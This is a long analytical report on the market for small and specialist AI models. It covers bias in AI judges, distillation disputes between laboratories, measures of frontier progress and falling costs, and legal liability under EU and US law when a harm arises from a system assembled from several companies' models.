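*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges prefer answers from their own model family. The study collected 9,312 judgments on 194 prompts, using four open-weight families. Each judge compared answers from every pair of families, but no model judged its own answers.

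A Qwen judge might often choose Qwen's answers just because they are good. To separate quality from favoritism, the researchers had different judges compare the same answers. The table shows the share of comparisons each family won, counting a tie as half a win.

| Family that wrote the answer | With a judge from the same family | Average with the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
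| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

All four model families did better with a related judge, by an average of 6.7 percentage points. That is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a well-known ranking of language models. Familiarity may explain much of the effect. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per word, and allowing for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%.

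The order of the answers mattered even more. When the researchers showed a judge the same two answers in reverse order, it picked a different winner 55.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Anyone who uses such a judge should show it each pair in both orders, which doubles the cost.

These were compressed versions of models from 2024, and stronger judges may be fairer. The preference also doesn't appear everywhere. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a large Qwen judge was 2.8 percentage points harder on Qwen's answers than the other judges were, and the family preferences were small overall. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models better at recognizing their own writing also favored it more. A judge's bias therefore probably depends on the task and on how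 recognizable each model's style is.

In a market built on one base model, judges would often evaluate models related to them. If 69% of specialists descend from Qwen, a Qwen judge that compares two random specialists will see one Qwen descendant and one unrelated model 43% of the time. Awuni and colleagues did not test outside firms' adaptations, and a specialist with a lot of further training may no longer write like its base model. But if the judge's preference for related models carries over, developers can improve their scores by choosing a base model from the judge's family. The company that makes the most popular judge would then also attract base-model customers.

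A mixed panel reduces this bias, but the choice of panel still affects the results. Replacing a panel that balanced the four families with other panels changed the outcome of 18.5% of comparisons.

### Who could do the judging

Frontier laboratories can supply the most capable judges, and customers can start using one in minutes. But a laboratory's judge may be grading the laboratory's own products, or specialist models trained on those products' outputs. The laboratory can also change the judge without warning, which would change the market's rankings.

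Independent evaluators have less reason to favor one seller. Arena shows people two anonymous answers and asks which is better, while Artificial Analysis combines scores from standard tests. Both are useful for choosing a general model, but they could not easily cover thousands of specialist models, because each narrow field needs its own tests and experts. Evaluators also need income, and one that charges the companies it ranks may be reluctant to offend them.

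Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed an open market of judges. Anyone can enter a model, and the models do most of the scoring. A human jury decides a small sample of cases, and the market rewards the models that agree most closely with the jury. No laboratory has to be in charge, and a biased judge should lose influence to a fairer one.

This works better when the judge's mistakes are common. Suppose a judge scores 10,000 answers and the jury rechecks 100 of them at random. If the judge is wrong on 5% of the answers, the jury will almost certainly see at least one mistake (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%). If the judge approves something dangerous once in a thousand answers, the jury has only a 9.5% chance of seeing it. Juries are better at correcting a widespread preference for one model family than at catching rare, severe mistakes. To catch those, the jury would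 have to focus on the riskiest cases instead of sampling at random.

Jurors also disagree with one another. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two language researchers gave the same verdict on only 266 of 400 pairs of answers. A market could average many verdicts on ordinary writing, but judging a security fix or a medical recommendation requires experts, who are scarce.

### Specialists inside general models

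Specialist models can also improve the general models they compete with. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training more than ten specialists, in fields such as mathematics and programming, and then combining their skills in one model.

For each field, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist on examples and then by trial and error with rewards. The general model, or student, then wrote its own answers to training tasks. At each point in an answer, the specialist for that field gave its probabilities for every possible next token. Training moved the student's probabilities toward the specialist's. Because the student works from its own attempts, it gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes. The formula is:

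L(θ) = w₁D(π_θ ‖ π₁) + w₂D(π_θ ‖ π₂) + …

Here π_θ stands for the student's probabilities, π₁ and π₂ for those of the specialists, and each *w* is the weight that DeepSeek gives a specialist. *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. Suppose only two next words are possible, and the specialist gives them 90% and 10% while the student gives each 50%. *D* is then 0.51. If training moves the student to 80% and 20%, *D* falls to 0.04.

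This is strong evidence that training specialists is a practical way to build a better general model. It is weaker evidence about small firms, because DeepSeek trained these specialists itself, and its system can handle teachers with trillions of parameters. The method also requires the teacher's full probabilities over the same set of tokens the student model uses, so DeepSeek couldn't use just any outside specialist. A laboratory could still have an outside specialist write answers and train its own model on them.

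DeepSeek also trained V4 to do some jobs that chatbots often give to a separate small model, such as deciding whether a question needs a web search or giving the conversation a title. A separate model has to process the whole conversation again. V4 reuses the computation it has already done, which makes responses faster and saves DeepSeek from maintaining another model. Sending every easy task to a small specialist model can therefore waste computation when the large model has already processed the material.

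A specialist firm might also sell its training tasks to a laboratory. Suppose a code-review firm has collected 5,000 real flaws, each with a test that shows whether a repair works. A laboratory could use those tests as rewards when training its general model, and might pay more for them than the firm's customers pay for reviews. The firm would then be helping to train a model that could replace it. Larger developers can also buy the whole firm, as Cohere did with AISLE.

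Frontier laboratories could therefore benefit from a successful small-model market. Thousands of firms would learn which tasks matter and how to check the answers, and some of that knowledge would reach the laboratories. If one of those tasks were part of a dangerous capability, that capability could appear sooner, even if the laboratories had lost many customers to the firms.

### The dispute over distillation

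Developers behind the frontier can also learn from leading models by distilling them, with or without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude models. Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) reported that Anthropic made a similar accusation in June against operators linked to Alibaba.

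In a joint warning published in September, three US agencies named six Chinese companies and said they had taken billions of tokens from American models since 2024 (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development (SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

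*U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the published figures don't measure how large a part distillation plays in China's wider AI sector. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to what a company gained from them. If each of the 44 million exchanges in Anthropic's two accusations contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 44 billion tokens, about 0.14% of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4. But training after pretraining uses far less data, so a small amount of excellent material could make a large difference at that stage.

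Both sides agree that distillation is an ordinary technique. Anthropic writes that laboratories routinely distill their own models into cheaper ones, and it objects to false accounts and broken terms of service. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of the Intelligence Industry Research Institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Each side has a commercial interest in its version of the dispute.

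Anthropic also argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards against uses such as biological weapons. The concern is real, but it applies to open-weight models in general, because anyone who can retrain a model can weaken its safeguards.

Blocking one source of training data moves some of the demand elsewhere. The Information reports in *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* that Chinese developers turned to Google's models after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defenses. Developers can also manage without distilling competitors' models. Stan (2026) writes in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that ByteDance's founder reportedly forbade the practice and accepted slower progress as a result.

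Broader limits do seem to slow followers. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays in several Chinese models, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5, to the laboratories' defenses against distillation and new US rules on overseas data centers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Because both restrictions tightened at about the same time, nobody can yet say how much of the delay comes from the limits on distillation. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) explains that distillation lets a developer make up for chips it can't buy, so blocking it also makes chip controls more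 effective.

A longer gap between releases lengthens the average diffusion lag, even if each new model is as close to the frontier at release as before. Suppose a follower's models are each four months behind the frontier at release. If it releases one every six months, its lag ranges from four to ten months and averages seven, while a release every twelve months gives a range of four to sixteen months and an average of ten.

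This delay would affect users well beyond China. By February 2026, Chinese models were the base for 70% of new derivatives on Hugging Face, so a European hospital and a criminal group might both wait longer for a better base model. That gives defenders more time to prepare, provided they can use frontier models in the meantime. The limits also give the laboratories more control over the small-model market, because a specialist firm that wants the best training examples would need a laboratory's permission to compete with it. The firm could get examples from open-weight models instead, as VulnLLM-R's developers mostly did, but many of the strongest open-weight models come from the companies that the limits are meant to slow.

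## Frontier progress and its spread while cheap models multiplied

Several measures of frontier progress sped up between 2024 and 2026 as cheap models spread, and open-weight models stayed only months behind the frontier. This is evidence against the idea that small models took enough money from frontier laboratories to slow them greatly, though the growth could hide a smaller slowdown.

### How large the market is

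Public figures measure the small-model market only indirectly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers to build a price index, but many of these models are large, and a posted price doesn't mean that anyone buys. Download counts can understate use, because a company can download a 7-billion-parameter model once and run it a million times a day on its own computers without leaving any public record.

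Forecasts are more dramatic than the data. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI's estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models, but this is an upper limit on capacity. *The AI race is shifting from bigger models to cheaper, smarter systems* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the investor Peter Fenton expects open-weight models to handle most AI usage soon.

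Even if Fenton is right, most of the money could stay with the frontier laboratories. *Frontier No More?*, an essay by the venture capital firm Madrona, puts the cost of the open-weight model MiniMax M3 at about a fifteenth that of closed frontier models. If models at that price processed 80% of all tokens, they would earn only 21% of the revenue.

So far, frontier AI companies' revenue has grown faster each year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, excluding Google's Gemini. Some of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so total growth speeds up even if neither company's growth rate rises.

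Many companies buy both small and large models. In Marshall (2026), *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, an Adobe executive describes using a cheaper model to select background material before a larger model does the main work. Upwork, a freelance marketplace, uses small tuned models for repeated tasks, such as matching freelancers to clients, and large models for open-ended work.

### What it costs to change models

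A router can send the next request to a different model immediately, but replacing the model inside a working product is much slower. In October 2026, VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, and 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system in the past year but kept the rest of the application. Of that group, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, including 36% who said it took more than a month, while 13% said it took almost no effort.

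In 45% of cases, either performance dropped and the company had to rework the application, or the company went back to its old model. VentureBeat didn't ask why companies switched or whether the new model was cheaper, so these figures can't show how many moved to small models. They also leave out companies that decided against switching because of the work they expected it to take.

Specialist models can make the problem worse. During internal testing, PayPal moved a shopping agent to a smaller model and trained that model further on PayPal's own examples. Accuracy improved, but not enough. The company later decided to do less of this training, partly because it has to repeat the work for each new model.

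When customers are slow to switch models, laboratories have more time for testing, but the first to release also gains an advantage. Slow switching also makes the market harder to study, since a cheap model released in March might not reduce a laboratory's sales until the summer.

### How fast the frontier is moving

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that from April 2024 the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast as before. Such indexes can compare models that took different tests. For a similar index of mathematics, Epoch AI estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty *b* for each question, with the chance of a right answer given by

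1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model that answers a few very hard questions can then score higher than one that answers many easy ones.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Three measures showed a clear acceleration. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Scores for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast as scores for the others. The fourth measure, in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

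The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and developers can easily reward correct ones in training. Progress may have been slower elsewhere. But software exploits can be checked and rewarded in the same way, so the acceleration probably extends to at least one dangerous capability.

The closest look inside a frontier laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen employees and examining data on released and unreleased models. They compared the growth of Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index since October 2025 with its growth over the previous year and a half. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

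That estimate depends on how the data are analyzed. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two explanations from METR for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

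Public release dates can make frontier progress look slower than it is, because laboratories have new capabilities in-house before they release them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. With internal models included, the pace itself seems to have risen.

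OpenAI's record of pretraining loss shows the sharpest change. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training. Cotra and Denain place the change in February 2026, after which loss fell about seven times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, the probability a typical model gave the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

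| Measure | What it follows | New pace compared with old | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Best score of any model | 1.9 times | April 2024 |
| METR time horizon | Length of software task a model can finish half the time | 1.4 times | October 2024 |
| Anthropic's version of the index | Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Prediction of unseen code | 7.1 times | February 2026 |

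The last row doesn't mean that OpenAI's models became useful seven times as fast. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. The capability indexes also show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR suggested on December 5 that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, which loss doesn't measure (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

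Another possible explanation for the break is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then caught up, as a commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI's president had described the company's spring 2026 model as two years of research coming together at once. If gw is right, some of the improvement was overdue, and loss may not keep falling at the new rate.

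### Computing capacity and what laboratories spend on it

Chip sales don't show the same acceleration. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the computing power of the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

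Neither figure fully measures how much work the chips can do. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The same data center can train a frontier model, run it for customers or host a hundred small models, so chip sales would keep growing whether frontier or small models were gaining market share.

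The laboratories' own spending is more informative. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has grown about 3x a year. The mathematical models' worked examples assumed that a laboratory's investment grows 3x a year, or 2x if small models take many of its customers. Neither company's spending growth appears to have slowed to 2x yet.

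### How fast capabilities get cheaper

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares this decline to a $50,000 car selling for $296 two years later.

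The price in their best-known example fell even faster. In January 2025, o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. That is a drop of about 725-fold, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at the average rate.

Both models in that example come from OpenAI. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, takes this as a reason to think open-weight models threaten the laboratories less than people suppose, because the laboratories' own models get cheaper too. This also matters for safety, because a criminal who buys a cheap closed model needs an account, and the laboratory can watch for misuse and close the account, while a criminal with an equally capable open-weight model can use it without anyone's permission.

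Estimates of the price decline vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier figures from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. A commenter on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* considered a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall reasonable, or slightly high.

Zhu's quality-adjusted price index fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 2.1-fold, much more slowly than Roodman's. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens, which outweighed the lower price of each token. The index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of the models but moved the index by 0.49 log points a year.

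Roodman tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu tracks prices across the whole market. If a harmful task costs $10,000 today, it would cost $100 in about 1.8 years at Roodman's rate and in about 6.3 years at Zhu's. Roodman's rate is the better guide to when someone on a small budget could first do the task, because an attacker can choose the cheapest model available. Zhu's is closer to the fall in what an ordinary business pays. But Roodman's benchmarks consist of short problems with known answers, and a long attack on a computer network might not get cheaper as quickly.

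### How far behind open-weight models are

On general tests, open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by only three or four months. Models that fit on a personal computer are further behind, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts their lag at a year or less.

When the frontier accelerates, a steady lag in months represents a growing gap in capability. If frontier progress has become 1.9 times as fast, a four-month lag now covers as much improvement as almost eight months did before. For the lag to have stayed steady, developers of open-weight models must be improving faster too. Some of their speedup may come from distillation, and some from methods that have spread despite the laboratories' secrecy.

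Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had built working exploits for six versions of Firefox in a controlled test, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The model worked backward from security patches that had not yet reached users. Anthropic had reported similar work by Mythos in April, so this dangerous capability took about seven months at most to reach an open-weight model, counting from that announcement. The tests weren't identical, and GLM 5.3 may still be well behind Mythos on harder targets.

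At $1,000 an exploit, people who could never afford to train the model can afford to use this capability. In the AISLE dispute, the best argument for Mythos was that cheap models could find flaws, but nobody had shown that they could exploit them. That gap has narrowed a great deal for software whose patches are public but not yet installed.

### Could small models have caused any of this?

Cheap models and frontier sales grew together. This fits the view that small models help frontier work, but it also fits the view that they slow it, if one of several other possible factors sped it up more.

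AI's own contribution to research is the leading explanation for the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI assistance supplied 80% of the increase, everything else added only 0.18. Small models could account for at most part of that 0.18, unless they were also holding progress back and AI assistance more than made up for it.

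Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks 80% is too high. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. He uses a formula in which the rate of progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × R^0.45

where *L* is research labor, human or AI, and *R* is the computing power for experiments. If both double, progress doubles, but doubling the labor alone raises progress by only 46%. Counting the extra computing power separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

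This disagreement matters for small models because computing power costs money. If AI assistance did nearly all the work, a laboratory could lose some revenue and keep accelerating, but if Tadepalli is right, losing the revenue that pays for experiments would slow research more.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration may simply be the benefit of large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. If so, it could have happened without much help from small models or AI researchers.

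Investment can grow rapidly even if small models are slowing it. Suppose laboratories would have increased their investment 5x a year without small models, but increase it only 4x a year with them. If shared progress is 4x a year, the capability from the earlier worked example would arrive about four months later. An observer who saw only that investment had quadrupled every year might conclude that small models had no effect.

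Madrona sees signs of such a loss. It cites large customers, including Uber and Priceline, that now limit their spending on tokens, and says OpenAI cut its infrastructure target from about $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion. That cut is large, but Madrona also mentions scarce chips, local opposition to data centers and preparation for a stock market listing as possible reasons. Madrona invests in startups that would gain from a weaker frontier. Spending could also still triple every year under the smaller plan.

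A shortage of computing power may also be hiding the effect. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. When a laboratory can sell all its capacity, it can replace a customer who leaves for a small model with another customer. It would start to lose revenue only when supply caught up with demand.

### What would settle it

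Customer records would help most, because researchers could use them to compare companies that adopt small models with similar companies that do not, and see whose spending on frontier models grows faster afterward. If adopters' spending rose from $100,000 to $130,000 while the others' rose from $100,000 to $180,000, small models would seem to have cost the laboratories $50,000 in revenue per adopter, even though spending grew in both groups.

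In Benzell and Fradkin, *One LLM to rule them all?*, Fradkin describes trying a simpler version with usage data from OpenRouter. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, use of its predecessor dropped sharply, which he estimated as "about 80% cannibalization". Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash attracted a lot of use without noticeably affecting other models. A cheap model can therefore expand a market, at least on a service where customers can switch models unusually easily. But some of the apparent expansion may have been work that customers moved to OpenRouter from elsewhere.

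| What to observe | If small models drain the frontier | If small models feed it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier spending by companies that adopt small models | Grows more slowly than at similar companies | Grows faster |
| Laboratories' training budgets after a strong cheap release | Fall below earlier plans | Rise above them |
| Frontier revenue when open-weight releases are late | Speeds up | Slows down |
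| Time between new internal frontier models | Gets longer | Gets shorter |

Companies that choose small models may differ from other companies in ways that also affect their frontier spending, so sudden outside changes are a better test than comparing the two groups. On June 12, 2026, a government export order cut off access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, according to Madrona. If many customers moved to cheaper models and stayed with them once Fable was available again, the cheaper models were substitutes for Fable in that work. The recent delays to Chinese open-weight models are another possible test, although new chip rules arrived at about the same time. Because companies take weeks or months to replace a model, researchers would have to track spending for at least half a year after each event.

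Release dates need the most careful interpretation. Shorter gaps between frontier models could mean that small models are bringing in more revenue to fund frontier development, or that competition is making laboratories rush. Revenue data would help distinguish these explanations, since a laboratory that releases faster while earning less from each customer is probably under pressure. Price cuts are just as ambiguous. In November, Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at 20% less than the previous version, which could reflect cheaper rivals, lower running costs or both.

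The laboratories already have the best records for these tests, including how much they spend on each training run and when an internal model first reached a given score. METR saw such data at Anthropic but could publish only part of what it learned.

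## Who is responsible for a system assembled from many models

When a frontier laboratory's model causes harm, most of the records are at one company, but when a system assembled from many models does, several companies may each hold part of the record and be able to show that their own part worked. Critics of a small-model market expect this to leave nobody responsible, which is largely wrong for faulty products that injure customers but much more plausible when someone assembles a dangerous system on purpose.

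### One injury and five companies

In a hypothetical case, an Irish company starts selling an app in January 2027 that answers questions from people who have just left hospital. The company is the deployer, the business that offers the system to users. It buys the answers from a router company, which offers a dozen specialist medical models under a single model name. A fine-tuner made one of these models by further training an open-weight base model with 8 billion parameters. A judge supplier's model scores every answer before the user sees it.

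In March, a woman asks the app what she can take for back pain and what she should eat, given her kidney disease. The router splits the question. The medicines specialist receives only the part about back pain and recommends ibuprofen at a dose that is safe for most adults. The diet specialist gives sound advice about food and kidney disease. The judge compares each answer with the part of the question it addresses and passes both. The woman takes ibuprofen for two weeks, and it damages her kidneys.

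Both specialists correctly answered the questions they received. The split caused the harm because it separated the drug from the fact that made the drug dangerous.

| Company | What it knew | What it could have tested | What it could have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | People would adapt its model, but not for what | General medical knowledge | Nothing, once the weights were public |
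| Fine-tuner | Patients would ask its model about medicines | Questions that leave out an important illness | It could have trained the model to ask about other illnesses |
| Router company | Which questions it split | Whether splitting removes facts that change the answer | It could have kept medical questions whole |
| Judge supplier | Its model saw only partial questions | Whether its scores hold for the combined reply | It could have insisted on seeing the full question |
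| Deployer | Its users were ill, often in several ways | The whole app, with realistic patients | It could have delayed the launch |

The router company knew that it split questions, and the deployer knew about the patients, but neither put the two facts together. The deployer may not have known about the splitting, because it had bought what looked like one model.

A single company can give somebody the job of connecting such facts. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance. Five separate companies have no shared management to assign these jobs. They could assign them by contract, but only if the deployer knows enough about the system to ask.

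### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, and whether they apply to a model depends mostly on how much computation was used to train it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack.

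A common way to estimate training computation is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. If the base model in the example has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

That makes it a general-purpose model, but it would have to be trained on about 208 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Its developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, unless it releases the model under a free and open-source license. These duties don't include testing for dangerous capabilities.

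The fine-tuner has even fewer duties. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. For this model, that means training on about 5 trillion more tokens. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes about one fifteen-thousandth of the original computation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so these duties apply to almost no specialist models.

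A narrow model can also fall outside the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only transcribe speech. By the same reasoning, a model that can only write software exploits might not count as general-purpose, however dangerous it was. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk, but only if the model is general-purpose. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

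The deployer has separate duties as the provider of the finished system. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the Act's transparency rules have generally applied since August 2, 2026, so the app must make clear to patients that they are dealing with AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for the stricter rules on high-risk systems as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A medical app might be in the second group, but the woman was injured more than a year before the rules for that group take effect.

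### California and New York

The two main American state laws focus on the largest developers. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Training the base model in the example took about 1/140 of the law's computation threshold.

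New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same two thresholds. An earlier version also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no such clause. The earlier version would not have covered most cheap specialists either, but it might have covered a well-funded company that copied a frontier model's skills into a smaller one.

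| Law | Whom it covers | Which of the five it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic model duties | Developers of general-purpose models above about 10²³ operations | Base-model developer |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Developers above 10²⁵ operations, or whose models the Commission designates | None |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | None |
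| EU product liability | Makers of defective products and components | Deployer, and probably the router company |

Even a company that adapts a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would probably not count as a frontier developer under California's SB 53, because the definition requires the company to have used that much computing power itself. The law also excludes harm from a frontier model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. That is fair to a laboratory whose model played a trivial part in an attack, but in a system of five models, it could be very hard to establish which contributions were material.

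California's legislature anticipated this problem, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. Shared progress in algorithms will make the problem more pressing. If better algorithms keep making training 2.8 times as effective each year, as in the meek-models calculation, then in four years a developer could use about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations to match a model trained today with 10²⁶. That is below both the EU's systemic-risk threshold and California's. SB 53 calls for yearly recommendations on its definitions, starting by January 2027, but these are meant to keep the law focused on the frontier, so they are more likely to raise the threshold than to lower it.

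Neither law lets an injured person sue for a breach. State attorneys general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Both laws preserve other legal claims, so an American patient could still sue under ordinary negligence or product law. In New York, a laboratory can still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, which is easier when many companies supplied parts of the system.

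### What the injured patient can claim

The woman would do much better under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, she must show that the app was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, given its intended users and the other products it will foreseeably work with. An app for recently discharged patients that recommends ibuprofen to someone who has just mentioned kidney disease would probably fail that test.

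If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove the defect or the causal link, the court must presume it once she shows it is likely. The company can try to disprove it. A court can also order the company to disclose evidence, and presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses. The claimant can therefore sue without first working out which of five companies' models went wrong.

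The deployer is liable because it sold the app under its own name, and it is also liable for faulty components it chose to include. The router company's service probably counts as a component, because the app can't work without it. If that service was defective, the woman can recover the full amount from either company, which helps if one of them is bankrupt. The router company can escape liability by showing that the fault lay in the app's design or in the deployer's instructions, for example if the deployer asked for split questions to save money. The fine-tuner and judge supplier can argue that their parts weren't defective.

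A deployer that pays compensation can usually try to recover the money from the supplier at fault. But it may have agreed to waive that right, and the directive lets small software companies rely on such waivers. A deployer that buys from many small firms could therefore bear most of the cost itself, which gives it a strong reason to test the whole system.

These rules apply to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026).

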